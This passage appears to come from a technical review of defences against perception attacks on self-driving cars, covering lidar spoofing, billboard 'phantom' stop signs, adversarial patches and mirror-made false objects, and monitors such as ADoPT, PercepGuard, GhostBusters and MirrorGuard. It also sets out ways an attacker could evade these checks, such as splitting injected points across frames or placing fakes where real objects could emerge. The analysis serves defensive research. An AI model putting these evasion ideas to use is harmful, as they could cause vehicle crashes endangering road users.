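| Dense, fake pedestrian | 95.2% | 4.5% |
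| Sparse, fake car | 85.4% | 9.3% |

In the same tests, 3D-TC2 wrongly flagged between 16% and 21% of normal frames, so ADoPT was a clear improvement. But ADoPT used different settings for the two attacks. Against dense attacks, a cluster needed at least 17 points close together, while against sparse ones it needed only 9, spaced more widely. No one can predict which attack a car will face. If the car ran both settings and the two error rates held on the same roads, it would wrongly flag between 9.3% and 13.8% of normal frames. At ten frames a second, even a 4.5% error rate means 1,620 wrongly flagged frames an hour.

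ADoPT was also slow, taking 2.1 seconds to process a frame, or 0.7 seconds in a version that kept about 87% of the accuracy. A car at 50 km/h travels 29 metres in 2.1 seconds and almost 10 in 0.7. The dense attacks came from the 3D-TC2 experiments, which placed fakes at most 8 metres ahead, so the car would reach them before even the faster version raised an alarm. 3D-TC2 itself could process about 41 frames a second.

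### Real objects without a history

A real object becomes visible by coming into range, entering at the edge of the view, or emerging from behind something.

ADoPT should cope well with objects that come into range. A distant car first returns too few points to count as a cluster. By the time it returns the 17 needed, earlier frames contain some of its points, so ADoPT treats the cluster as an object with a history and does not flag it as fake. Objects that enter from the side are rarely a problem for a spinning lidar either, because it scans in every direction.

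Objects that emerge from behind something are much harder. A pedestrian walking out from behind a van at 1.5 metres a second uncovers about 15 centimetres of body per frame, and at close range that may be enough points for a cluster. No points from earlier frames lie there, so ADoPT would flag it. 3D-TC2 would also flag it, because MotionNet would predict background, or perhaps part of the van, where the detector reports a pedestrian. You et al. expected "any abrupt introduction of objects into a frame" to be detectable as an anomaly, and their rule makes no exception for real objects.

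Cho and colleagues recognised the problem and write that earlier frames help to separate sudden real points from sudden fake ones by linking them to points seen before. This works for a cyclist who passes behind a tree and reappears within a second, but not for someone the lidar hasn't seen yet. Their results also changed little as the history grew from 2 to 15 frames. If a longer history had shown many reappearing objects to be real, the results should have improved.

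Neither paper measured false alarms on newly revealed objects, and ADoPT's overall rate gives almost no information about them. In the earlier example, a car meets 200 new objects an hour, so at ten frames a second, those objects first appear in about 0.6% of frames. Flagging all of them instead of none would raise a monitor's overall false alarm rate by only about half a percentage point. A useful test would measure the false alarm rate only on frames in which a real object has just emerged.

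A better check would test whether the earlier frames could have shown the object. If a laser beam passed through a spot a tenth of a second ago and hit the road beyond it, the spot was empty. If a van blocked the beam, nobody knows what was there. Someone running at 3 metres a second covers only 30 centimetres between frames. A pedestrian who suddenly appears two metres from the nearest hidden space is therefore almost certainly false, but one who appears at the corner of a parked van could be real.

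Neither 3D-TC2 nor ADoPT makes this distinction. The fakes placed 5 to 8 metres ahead would mostly have stood on open road, where a sudden appearance is suspicious. An attacker who knew about the better check would put the false pedestrian at the corner of the van, where a real one might step out.

### What happens in the second frame

Both lidar studies tested fakes that lasted a single frame. If the attacker keeps injecting the same points, the first frame becomes part of the object's history. In the second frame, ADoPT finds old points in the cluster and no longer treats it as a possible fake, so the alarm stops while the fake is still there.

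Cho and colleagues suggest deleting detected fake points from the record, so that the object would look new in every frame. But this works only if ADoPT detects the attack in every frame. If it detects a sparse attack in 85.4% of frames and the errors are independent, it has a 21% chance of detecting the attack in all ten frames of a given second. It would also have to finish each deletion before the next frame arrives, a tenth of a second later.

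Deleting the points could be dangerous when the object is real. If ADoPT flags a pedestrian who has just emerged and deletes her points from the record, she will again have no history in the next frame, so it will flag and delete her again. ADoPT would keep erasing the history that could show she is real, much as Uber's software in Tempe discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

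You et al. left attacks that span several frames to future work. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about their check, but they didn't design their fake objects to evade it. An attacker could evade ADoPT by injecting eight points in one frame, too few to form a cluster under either setting, and adding the rest in the next frame.

### Why rain makes it harder

Rain weakens lidar signals, so it changes how many points a real object returns. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, found that a car 13 metres away can return from 50 to 100 points as the rain varies between 40 and 10 millimetres an hour. They argue that a check based on earlier frames will then either let fakes through, if its thresholds are raised, or give false alarms when real objects disappear and reappear.

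In one simulation of a low-resolution lidar, a real car 20 to 24 metres away returned 37 to 46 points in clear weather but at most 19 in heavy rain, and sometimes none. If a car vanished for over a second and then returned, ADoPT would treat it as new. Rain also shortens the sensor's range, so real objects first appear closer to the sensor, which leaves less time to build up a history.

Attackers also need fewer points in rain. Capraru and colleagues report that 10 to 20 well-placed points can make detectors identify a vehicle with high confidence. Some of these fakes would fall below the 17-point minimum that ADoPT used against dense attacks. The researchers did not test 3D-TC2 or ADoPT in rain, so the size of the effect on either is unknown.

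### Does it move like a person?

PercepGuard uses an object's history to check whether it moves like others of its class, rather than whether it was there before. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, designed it for attacks that change an object's label, for example by making a detector report the car in front as a person.

The tracker supplies a box for the object in each frame, described by its centre, height and width. A recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past inputs forward, updates that summary with each new box:

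gᵢ = R(bᵢ, gᵢ₋₁).

Here bᵢ is the newest box and gᵢ is the updated summary. The network estimates the object's class from gᵢ. Once the track is long enough, PercepGuard raises an alarm if this class differs from the detector's. For example, if the detector labels an object a person, but the object stays in the centre of the image while the car drives at 40 mph, it is probably a vehicle.

A newly revealed pedestrian isn't suspicious under this rule, but PercepGuard can't check her track until it has enough boxes. Its accuracy levelled off at four or five frames, which Man and colleagues say take 0.17 seconds for five frames at 30 frames a second. But the driving videos they used, from the public dataset BDD100K, had five frames a second, so five frames covered almost a second of movement. Five frames from a faster camera would show much less movement, and the accuracy might be lower.

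PercepGuard wrongly flagged about 5% of real objects in these videos and 8% in a driving simulator. For a car that meets 200 new objects an hour, 5% would mean ten false alarms an hour. The rates cover all test objects, so they don't show how often PercepGuard flags an object that has just emerged. Such objects could well be harder, because a car coming out from behind a truck is at first a narrow, upright strip, and its box has the shape of a person's. Objects that enter at the edge of the camera's view have the same problem, because they are partly cut off. Man and colleagues advise passing the alarm to the planner as a warning, not as an instruction to ignore the object.

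PercepGuard can catch some false objects as well as false labels. When the researchers displayed a stop sign on a monitor mounted on a moving truck, PercepGuard flagged every case in which the object detector reported the sign, because real stop signs stay in place. But the movement of a poster on a wall or of a car's mirror reflection would not necessarily look wrong.

### Attackers who know the check

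Man and colleagues tested adaptive attackers, unlike the two lidar studies. The attacker in their experiments searched for a pattern on the back of a car that made the detector report a person and also made PercepGuard's network agree. The search minimised

size of the change + 100 × (failure to fool the detector) + 100 × (failure to fool PercepGuard).

Such a pattern can change the detected box from wide to tall, which makes the car's track look more like a person's. With the largest patch, PercepGuard's detection rate fell from 100% to 85.7%. When the attacker could alter most of the scene with a simulated projector, the rate fell to 42.4%.

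The researchers then gave the network the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object. A person might stay at the same distance from a parked car, but not from one doing 30 mph. How well this worked depended on which sensors the attacker controlled:

| Sensors under attack | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9% |
| Camera and wheel speed | 85.3% |
| All three | 72.7% |

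These figures come from the simulator, while the 85.7% without speed data comes from real videos, so the different data may explain part of the improvement. Comparing the four rows with each other is more informative. The car's own speed matters most, and an attacker who can falsify it removes much of the benefit.

PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks on real roads, including all the adaptive ones. The attacks were shown on a monitor mounted on a truck or projected from the following car. The two it missed were pictures of people, shown while both vehicles were moving at about 2 mph, a normal walking speed. But the 40-inch monitor could show only the smallest of the simulated patches. The researchers estimate that the largest would need a 120-inch screen, so the road tests left out the strongest attacks.

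Later results were less favourable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested PercepGuard on 147 attacked sequences and reported an F1 score of 0.781. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 5% would give about 0.97 if half the sequences were attacks. The paper promotes a rival defence, and the sequences were difficult to construct, so the retest isn't decisive, but the gap is large.

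*FlyTrap* (2025), which presents an attack on drones that follow a target by camera, tested PercepGuard and a second consistency check called VOGUES. It notes that a defence should tolerate the disturbance from an ordinary umbrella, because false alarms would otherwise stop the drone from working normally. VOGUES raised more alarms under attack than during normal tracking, but *FlyTrap* attributes this to attacks that failed to fool the object detector consistently across frames. A more reliable attack might therefore raise fewer alarms.

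### Voting over a series of images

A monitor can also examine a sign in each image separately and combine the results. Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, did this for real traffic signs with stickers that made a classifier misread them. Their check brightens each image and runs the classifier again. A clean sign should keep its label, while the effect of the stickers may disappear. If g and g′ are the classifier's probabilities before and after brightening, the score is

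J = min[D(g ‖ g′), D(g′ ‖ g)], where D(g ‖ g′) = Σ g log(g / g′)

and the sum runs over all sign types. An image with a score above a threshold counts as attacked, and the majority of recent images decides.

The researchers filmed clean and stickered signs while approaching them from about 15 metres. The table gives the share of frames that the check judged correctly with one of the two classifiers they used.

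| Sign | One image | Current image and ten earlier ones | All images so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 87.4% | 88.6% | 93.0% |
| Clean speed limit sign | 85.4% | 87.4% | 98.6% |
| Clean yield sign | 92.6% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Stickered stop sign | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Stickered speed limit sign | 95.8% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Stickered yield sign | 86.3% | 89.8% | 83.3% |

Kaur and colleagues prove that a vote over enough images is more accurate than a check of a single image if the check is right more than half the time and its errors are independent. For the clean stop sign, a vote over 11 images would have been right 99.9% of the time if the errors were independent, but it was right only 88.6% of the time. The errors were evidently not independent, probably because whatever misled the check in one image, such as the light, was still present in the next. Track confirmation has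 the same weakness against a poster, which also stays in place from one image to the next.

This method doesn't treat a new sign as suspicious, since it can check the first image without needing others. But it would wrongly flag the clean stop sign in about one image in eight, and the vote takes time to correct that. It also assumes that the tracker always correctly identifies which images show the same sign. All the filmed signs were real, so the results show how well the check detects a false label, not a false object.

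### Why a disappearance is easier to judge

When a tracked object disappears, the monitor has a record of what it was and where it should be. *AdROD*, published in August 2026, has a second mode that uses this record to search for missing stop signs. Once a tracked sign has been missing for more than three frames, *AdROD* runs up to ten randomly altered versions of the detector, one after another, and stops when one finds the sign near the position predicted from its past movement.

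In an outdoor test using a real stop sign with an adversarial patch, the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres, so the car had time to establish a track. Between 8 and 4 metres, it fooled the undefended detector in every frame. With the second mode running, the attack succeeded in only 5.8% of frames over the whole approach. The defence was weaker on recordings from an outside security challenge, where it cut the success rates of two patches from 76% and 72% to about 34% each.

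If the sign vanished for a harmless reason, a false alarm wastes some computing time but doesn't make the car brake or ignore a real object. A false alarm about a new object can do much more harm if it makes the car ignore a pedestrian. A new object also has no earlier track to compare with. *AdROD* therefore leaves false objects out of scope and says that detecting them would require other checks, such as verifying that the object exists or fits its surroundings.

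*AdROD* tested adaptive attackers against its first mode, which runs the altered detectors all the time. Attackers who knew everything except the random numbers raised their success rate from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. The second mode is more obviously vulnerable, because a patch that works from the moment the sign comes into view and never fails prevents any track from forming, so the defence never starts. *AdROD* describes such an attack as difficult to sustain and suggests running the altered detectors periodically as a fallback.

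A parked truck could make this attack easier. If the truck hides the patched sign until the car is 8 metres away, the sign first comes into view at a distance where the patch fooled the detector in every frame of the outdoor test. The sign then has no history of earlier detections, so *AdROD*'s second mode cannot detect a disappearance.

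## What can be checked without waiting?

The methods described so far can do little about a stop sign that a digital billboard shows for half a second. At ten frames a second, the sign appears in five frames. The capped CUSUM monitor in the earlier example needs six to raise an alarm, however high the scores are, while a 3-of-5 rule would already have confirmed the sign. The sign's lack of history is little evidence of an attack, since a newly revealed real sign has none either. A monitor can still examine the few frames it has and compare them with a map or with what other models or cameras detected at the same moment.

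### Half a second on a billboard

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues use the term "phantom" for a flat image that a car treats as a real object. They showed such images to two driver-assistance systems from around 2020. Autopilot, in a Tesla Model X, can steer and brake, while the Mobileye 630 is a device that only warns the driver.

| System | Image | How they showed it | Reaction |
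|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, older computer (HW 2.5) | Pedestrian | Projected onto a closed road | Braked from 18 to 14 mph |
| Tesla, newer computer (HW 3) | Stop sign | For 0.5 seconds in an advertisement on a 42-inch television | Stopped in the middle of the road |
| Mobileye 630 | Road signs | Projected, and inserted into an advertisement | Gave the driver false notifications |

To find the shortest display that works, the researchers put a screen two metres in front of the Tesla and projected stop signs onto it for between 41 milliseconds and one second. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. The Mobileye device needed only about 125 milliseconds, according to the security company Kaspersky. The project's web page also gives 125 milliseconds for the Tesla billboard test, but *Demo*, the paper on that test by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), gives 500.

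The Tesla's longer response time may come from a confirmation rule. If so, the rule did little to stop the attack, because the attacker only had to show the image for a few more frames. In a car with spatial memorization, the effect could last much longer than the image.

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should have detected nothing where the projector showed a pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car acts on what its camera detects even if the other sensors don't confirm it. That policy is reasonable for pedestrians, because radar can miss them. The billboard test is weaker evidence for the policy, because a television is solid and radar can't detect what is on the screen.

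These tests show that the attacks can work on a road, but not how often, and current cars may react differently.

### A committee of four

The same researchers designed a defence called GhostBusters, which uses only the camera. When the detector finds a road sign, four small neural networks each examine a different aspect of it:

- The context network sees the area around the sign, with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
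- The surface network sees the sign in close-up and looks for textures that shouldn't be there, such as bricks or leaves.
- The light network sees only the brightness of each pixel, because a projected sign is usually brighter than a painted one.
- The depth network sees how far each part of the image has moved since the previous frame. A real sign on a post shifts against its background as the car approaches, while a projection moves with the wall behind it.

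A fifth network combines the internal results of the other four and decides whether the sign is real. The whole check takes 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a graphics processor. The depth network needs two consecutive frames, so the only wait is for one more frame.

A patent application for the design, *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), reports tests of the system with some of the networks missing. In each test, the researchers set the alarm threshold so that the system flagged no real sign in the test images.

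| Networks used | Phantoms caught |
|---|---|
| All four | 99.4% |
| All except context | 99.3% |
| All except surface | 98.7% |
| All except light | 98.7% |
| All except depth | 66.7% |
| Context and surface only | 98.6% |
| Surface only | 79.6% |
| One ordinary network instead of the committee | 90.6% |

Removing the depth network lowers detection by a third, to 66.7%, but removing the light network as well raises it to 98.6%, so depth may not be essential. Adding the light network's information shouldn't reduce detection that much, and the strict threshold is probably the cause. If one real sign in the test gets an unusual score, the threshold has to move far enough to accept it, and many phantoms are then accepted too. The differences between rows are therefore less reliable than they look. The advantage over a single network is also uncertain, because *Protecting Autonomous Cars from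 Phantom Attacks* (2023), a journal article on the same defence, reports 97.6% for that network.

A system that raised no false alarms in the test could still raise some on the road. The test set contained 5,108 images. If half of them showed real signs, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 0.12% and the test could still find none. At that rate, a car that meets 200 new objects an hour would raise a false alarm about every four hours. This estimate is optimistic because the researchers set the threshold on the same images, and many of the images came from the same drives.

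The real signs came from night drives through a city, and the phantoms were projections onto nine kinds of surface. The results therefore don't cover daylight or the television that stopped the Tesla. A screen is smooth, so the surface network would have less to detect, though the context network might detect that the sign is in the middle of an advertisement.

Still, the committee has an advantage over all the time-based methods because it doesn't count an object's sudden appearance as evidence of an attack. A real stop sign that a truck has just uncovered should look like any other real stop sign, except perhaps in the first frame or two, when the truck still covers part of the sign and fills much of the area that the context network examines.

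The researchers also attacked the committee with eight published methods, assuming an attacker who knew its design. The committee stayed more accurate than its individual members, by more than 50% on average. In practice, an attacker with a projector has less control than the attacker in these tests, because headlights, daylight and the texture of the wall change the image.

All these figures come from the committee's own designers. *PhaDe* and *DeGhost*, two 2024 papers that cite *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), present newer detectors for the same kind of attack.

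### Two models, one image

A monitor can also give the same image to a second model and see whether the two agree. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared object detectors, which draw a box around each object, with instance segmentation models, which mark the pixels that belong to it. Two findings match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap by at least half, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the boxes cover. If the detector reports N₁ objects, the segmentation model reports N₂, and M of them match, the consistency score is

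C = 2M / (N₁ + N₂).

A score of 1 means complete agreement, and a low score suggests an attack.

The researchers took 1,000 images of roads and altered their pixels to fool one model at a time. They tested 30 pairs of models and measured how often an attacked image would look more suspicious than a clean one. It did more than 85% of the time for every pair, and 99.9% of the time for the best. Surprisingly, the best pairs were models with similar designs. An attack on one usually fooled the other too, but the two models then reported different numbers of objects, with different sizes and labels.

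The attacks did create false objects. In one pair, the attacked detector reported many riders and motorcycles that the segmentation model did not. But these attacks were designed to cause as many errors as possible, and someone who wants to stop a car needs only one false sign. Suppose both models find the same ten real objects, and a poster makes the detector also report a stop sign. The score is then 20/21, or about 0.95, which is higher than the 0.91 that clean images averaged for one of the pairs in the study.

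The monitor could check each object separately and flag any sign that only one model detects. That would catch the poster, but an average of 0.91 implies that roughly 9% of detections in clean images have no match. Many of those are probably small or distant objects. The rate for nearby signs could be much lower, but someone would have to measure it.

Pairing similar models could also be the wrong choice against posters. A poster stays in one place and is designed to produce one particular label, so if it fools two similar models, both will probably detect the same sign in the same place. Models with different designs would be less likely to make the same mistake.

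Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who fooled both models and pushed their outputs towards agreement. The average score rose to 0.52, from 0.1 or less when the attacker targeted one model, but the monitor still ranked attacked images as more suspicious 95% of the time. This attacker was also trying to disrupt the whole image, so the result is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect a single false sign on which both models agree.

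In their only physical test, they drove towards a printed stop sign with an altered pattern. The pattern fooled the detector at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found the sign, and the monitor logged an alarm. The sign was real, so this was a hiding attack.

Comparing models helps against patterns that exploit a weakness of one model, but it would not help against the advertisement that stopped the Tesla. The advertisement contained an ordinary picture of a stop sign, which any good model should recognise. The committee addresses that problem by checking for evidence that a convincing picture is only a picture.

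### Several cameras, one moment

*AD²*, the three-camera detector mentioned earlier, uses one network to condense each image into 64 numbers, a second to compare the overlapping views, and a third to compare two time steps 0.05 seconds apart. It then classifies the scene as normal or as one of three attacks: blurring, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, or faint pixel changes that make an object detector report objects that aren't there.

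The attacks included false objects, but only as digital changes to simulated images. *AD²* classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. A rival detector, CyberDet, got 98.1% right, so the test may not have been very difficult. The training data contained the same three attacks as the test, and each leaves its own traces in the pixels, which a network could learn to recognise without comparing the cameras. The researchers did not test attackers who knew about the detector.

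Comparing cameras should work best when an attack affects only one of them. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) describes how attackers can create false objects by projecting patterns of light into a camera, using effects such as lens flare. A second camera in a different position would be unlikely to show the same object in a matching place. But the comparison doesn't expose a false sign on a billboard, because both cameras record it.

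The difference between two cameras' views gives the distance to a sign, and the distance gives its true size. The patent application lists an incorrect size as a possible indication of a phantom, though the committee doesn't check for this. A 42-inch television is only about 52 centimetres tall, while a standard American stop sign is about 75 centimetres across. The sign that stopped the Tesla filled only one corner of the screen, so a size check could have rejected it at once. To a single camera, it could have passed for a full-sized sign farther away. But a large roadside billboard could defeat the size check by showing the sign at full size.

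A camera pair could also catch the projected pedestrian, whose head and feet would both be at the height of the road.

Tests on real roads would be more useful than further simulations. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2025) used recordings from real drives, made with a mid-range and a long-range camera. Combining the two cameras with several other defences and a vote across frames reduced the attacks' success rate from 37.4% to 18.2%. But the study concerned real signs and lights that attacks or bad conditions had altered, and the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the second camera.

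### When the explanation changes

A monitor can also compare the explanations that some driving models write. *Lost in Fog* tested this by running Alpamayo R1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1,996 driving scenes, then again after adding noise or fog or changing the brightness. A change of even one word in the explanation counted as an alarm. In one example, the model's plan changed from keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead to driving on because nothing needed its attention.

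The researchers classed a planned path as unsafe if it differed from the original by more than 5 metres. The paper's formula combines the distances at all 64 points of the path, so 5 metres is equivalent to a difference of only about 0.6 metres at each point.

| Condition | Unsafe changes that raised an alarm | False alarms when the path stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest noise | 78.7% | 4.1% |
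| Heaviest noise | 63.3% | 27.1% |
| All eight conditions | 64.7% | 10.2% |

The alarm worked only because the researchers had a clean copy of every scene. A car in fog has no fog-free version of what its camera sees. *Lost in Fog* therefore proposes comparing successive frames and raising an alarm if their explanations change abruptly without a corresponding change in the scene. The researchers have not yet tested this.

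When a new stop sign appears, the model's explanation should change. If it was keeping its lane because the road was clear, it should now plan to stop, whether the sign is real or adversarial. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the scene itself has changed, and the camera image can't show that because the pixels change in both cases.

Lidar might allow an immediate check for some objects. When a truck uncovers a real sign, lidar records that the truck has moved and that an upright panel stands behind it. When a billboard flashes a stop sign, lidar records the same billboard as before. A sudden new reason to brake would then be suspicious if the shapes around the car had not changed. But traffic lights and electronic speed limit signs can also give the car a new reason to brake without changing any shapes. The rule would have to exempt them, so an attacker could use a false red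 light instead.

Ordinary changes in light could also cause false alarms. Darkening the images changed 39% of the explanations, although the average error of the planned path grew by only 5 centimetres. A car entering a tunnel might well set off the alarm. The method is also still slow. The model took 8 to 15 seconds per frame on a powerful graphics processor, and a car at 50 km/h travels at least 110 metres in that time. The study included no attacks or false objects, so it gives no detection rate for either.

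### What a map can add

A car can check a sign against a map without waiting for more frames. According to Boing Boing's *Autonomous vehicles fooled by drones that project too-quick-for-humans road-signs* (2019), Mobileye argued that semi-autonomous cars could use other inputs, such as GPS, to offset false visual data. If the map shows no stop sign there, that is a reason to doubt the one the car detected.

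How strongly a sign's absence from the map suggests an attack depends on how often real signs are missing from it. Suppose, for illustration, that a car passes 20 real stop signs an hour, that the map lacks one in every 1,000 of them, and that an attack happens once in 10,000 hours, as in the earlier example. In 10,000 hours the car passes 200,000 real stop signs, of which 200 are unmapped, and one false sign. Treating every unmapped stop sign as an attack would cause 200 false alarms, far fewer than the 20,000 in the earlier example, but an unmapped stop sign would still be real about 99.5% of the time.

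A car that ignored every unmapped sign would therefore nearly always be wrong, often at roadworks, where missing a sign is dangerous.

The map is more useful when combined with another check. Suppose a system like the committee catches 99.4% of false signs and wrongly flags 0.1% of real ones. On average, it would flag 0.2 of the 200 real unmapped signs, compared with 0.994 false signs from the single attack. A sign that is both unmapped and flagged would then have about an 83% chance of being false.

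This calculation assumes that unmapped signs look as normal as other signs, which is doubtful. A temporary sign may stand on a portable frame in the middle of a lane, or a worker may hold it on a pole. A context network trained on permanent signs could flag such placements. If it flagged 5% of temporary signs instead of 0.1%, there would be ten false alarms for the one attack, and the probability would fall to about 9%. Designers should measure the false alarm rate on temporary signs separately, because the map cannot confirm them.

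The map check also depends on knowing where the car is. Where a service road runs beside a motorway, a position error of a few metres can match a sign to the wrong road. Boing Boing makes the more general point that combining several weak defences may not work.

### Real signs without authority

Someone could also buy or make a metal stop sign and put it on a post at the roadside. The car would correctly report a stop sign, and the sign would be false only in that it was put up without authority.

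The table compares such a replica with three other cases. Its entries are expectations based on how each check works, not test results.

| Check | Stop sign in an advertisement | Poster that one model misreads | Replica on a post | Genuine temporary sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context, surface, light and depth | Probably flagged | Uncertain | Passes | Passes, unless its position looks odd |
| Second model | Passes | Flagged | Passes | Passes |
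| Second camera, with size | Flagged if the size is wrong | Flagged if the size is wrong | Passes | Passes |
| Map | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

The replica does at least as well as the genuine temporary sign on every check. Better cameras or models wouldn't change this, since the two signs can be physically identical. The signs Wang and colleagues put up on a parking roof had no authority either, and production cars recognised them.

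To tell the two apart, a car would need information about who put the sign up. Road authorities could publish a register of temporary signs, or roadworks could broadcast a digitally signed message that cars can verify. Nassi and colleagues expect that communication between vehicles and their surroundings might give attackers fewer opportunities but would not eliminate phantom attacks. A valid message would be strong evidence that a sign is genuine, but a missing one would be much weaker evidence that it is fake, because a police officer who puts out a sign after a crash may have no time to register it.

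Without such a system, the car can require more or less evidence depending on the sign's instruction. Obeying a replica that lowers the speed limit usually delays the car a little, while obeying one that raises the limit from 30 to 80 km/h beside a school could kill someone. The car could therefore accept most lower limits on sight, but speed up only if its map supports the higher limit. It would still stop for a replica stop sign at a crossroads, as most human drivers would.

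## What if the false object stays in view as long as a real one?

A roadside mirror can make a lidar report a solid object that stays in view for several seconds and moves smoothly from one scan to the next. Track confirmation accepts such an object as readily as a real one. But a reflection differs physically from a direct view, and a monitor can measure the difference before the track is confirmed.

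### How a mirror makes a false car

A lidar times each laser pulse's trip out and back, and calculates distance on the assumption that the pulse travelled in a straight line. If the pulse hits a mirror, it may bounce onto another object and return the same way. The lidar then records a point in the direction of the mirror, at

measured distance = distance to mirror + distance from mirror to object.

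If the mirror is 5 metres away and a parked car is 4 metres from the mirror, the lidar places the car 9 metres away, behind the mirror. Many pulses take this route in each scan, so the points form a copy of one side of the car. The mirror can also reflect the approaching vehicle itself.

A flat mirror preserves shapes and speeds, so the copy of a parked car stands still on the road, and the copy of the approaching vehicle moves at that vehicle's speed. Both behaviors are normal for a car, so a check like PercepGuard, which compares an object's movement with its class, would probably not flag either copy.

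Pulse fingerprints don't help against a false object made with a mirror. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes lidars that send pulses in pairs with a random time gap and accept only pairs that return with the same gap. An attacker who fires a laser rapidly enough can match the gap by chance, so the paper's design also varies the relative strength of the two pulses. A mirror returns the lidar's own pulses, so the gap stays the same. It should also weaken both pulses by the same fraction, which would preserve their relative strength.

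*MirrorDrift* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that mirrors get past pulse fingerprinting. In an indoor test, a moving mirror produced false points on four lidar models, including one that fingerprints its pulses. In later tests with that model, the mirror caused errors of up to 6 metres in the lidar's estimated position. The attack was aimed at positioning, not at making a car brake.

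Earlier lidar consistency checks do poorly as well. In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) tried three of them on 191 false objects produced by a real mirror. Neither ADoPT, which looks for objects without a history, nor CARLO, which looks for violations of the rules of occlusion and free space, flagged any. Shadow-Catcher, which examines the empty region behind an object, flagged 68% of the false objects but also, in simulation, 100% of comparable real cars. The researchers rebuilt these checks from published descriptions and simplified ADoPT, so the original versions might do somewhat better.

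### What the driving software did

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) produced the false objects in experiments on a closed campus site, described in *Seeing is Deceiving*. They drove a Kia Soul, equipped with a roof-mounted lidar and the open-source driving system Autoware, at about 8 km/h towards a mirror at the corner of a turn.

Autoware's detector reported an "unknown" object with low confidence for the smallest of three mirrors, a car with 65% confidence for the middle one, and a car with 74% confidence for the largest. (The abstract of the conference version, in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), links the 74% to the smallest mirror, which conflicts with the fuller account.) Autoware also combined several scans into a grid of occupied space, so waiting longer only established the false object more firmly.

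Yahia and colleagues then tested the largest mirror with Autoware driving the car. They write that the car stopped "in every successful attack", but don't say how many attempts failed. The mirror's angle determined when the false car appeared. At one angle, it appeared suddenly within a few metres, and the real car braked hard. At another, it appeared early and stayed in view, and the real car stopped before reaching the turn. A longer confirmation period would not have helped in the second case, and the first left little time for one.

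The detector's label mattered less than it might seem from these confidence figures, because Autoware stops for any obstacle in its path, whatever the label. When Bouferroum and colleagues reanalysed the recordings, the same type of detector called the false object a car in only 13 of 216 scans. With the largest mirror, however, the false object counted as an obstacle on the vehicle's path in 41 of 85 scans.

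A second sensor can help identify the false object. Yahia and colleagues pointed a thermal camera at the place where the lidar reported a car, and found that it was the same temperature as the surrounding ground. Hot weather, rain or a dirty lens can weaken this check. An ordinary camera shouldn't show a car there either, but cameras miss real objects in the dark, so a disagreement between the two sensors doesn't by itself prove that the lidar is wrong.

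### Physical signs of a reflection

MirrorGuard is a software filter that removes false points before the rest of the driving system receives them. Three of its five authors also worked on the mirror attack. The filter relies on the path the light takes, which has these consequences:

- Every false point lies in a direction that passes through the mirror.
- The mirror is opaque, so the lidar cannot directly see anything behind it.
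- The light reflects off the mirror on the way out and again on the way back. If the mirror reflects a fraction ρ of the light, only ρ² remains, which makes the false points dimmer.

The first two can be combined into one geometric test. For each point, the filter calculates

λ = distance along the beam to the mirror's plane / measured distance to the point.

In the example above, λ is 5/9, or about 0.56. A value between 0 and 1 means the mirror's plane lies between the sensor and the point. If the beam also crosses that plane within the mirror's edges, the sensor cannot have measured the point directly.

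The false points in the real recordings were 14% to 17% as bright as the background at the same range. Two reflections can't easily explain so large a loss, since a mirror that reflects 90% of the light would still return 81% after both. The reflected surface and the angle at which light hit it probably account for much of the rest. An attacker has some choice over what the mirror reflects, so dimness is weaker evidence than geometry.

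Another approach to reflections is to train a model to detect reflective interference with lidar, as Solanki, Beirne and colleagues did in *ReAL* (2025). According to Bouferroum and colleagues, the model was tested with a simple lidar at short range in a laboratory, and it doesn't identify which points are false.

### What four scans can establish

MirrorGuard first searches each scan for possible mirrors. It sets aside the ground, groups the remaining points into clusters, and looks for flat, nearly upright clusters that are much brighter than other surfaces at a similar distance. Any cluster that appears behind such a surface, in the directions the surface covers, becomes a candidate for removal. Other shiny surfaces also meet these criteria, so MirrorGuard needs more evidence before removing a candidate.

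The filter then follows each candidate from scan to scan and gives it a score:

score = n × w × ln(1 + c) / ( √r × [1 + (κ / 0.25)²] ).

The number of scans, up to 30, is n, and w is the fraction of the cluster seen through the suspected mirror. The cluster has c points, its distance is r metres, and κ measures its brightness. The filter uses the medians of w, c, r and κ over the scans so far.

A candidate qualifies after at least four scans if its score is above a threshold or if it is very dark. A candidate with κ = 0.25 needs twice the n of an almost black one to reach the same score. Smaller candidates can qualify after two scans under a separate rule. In every case, the filter also checks that the points lie behind a suspected mirror.

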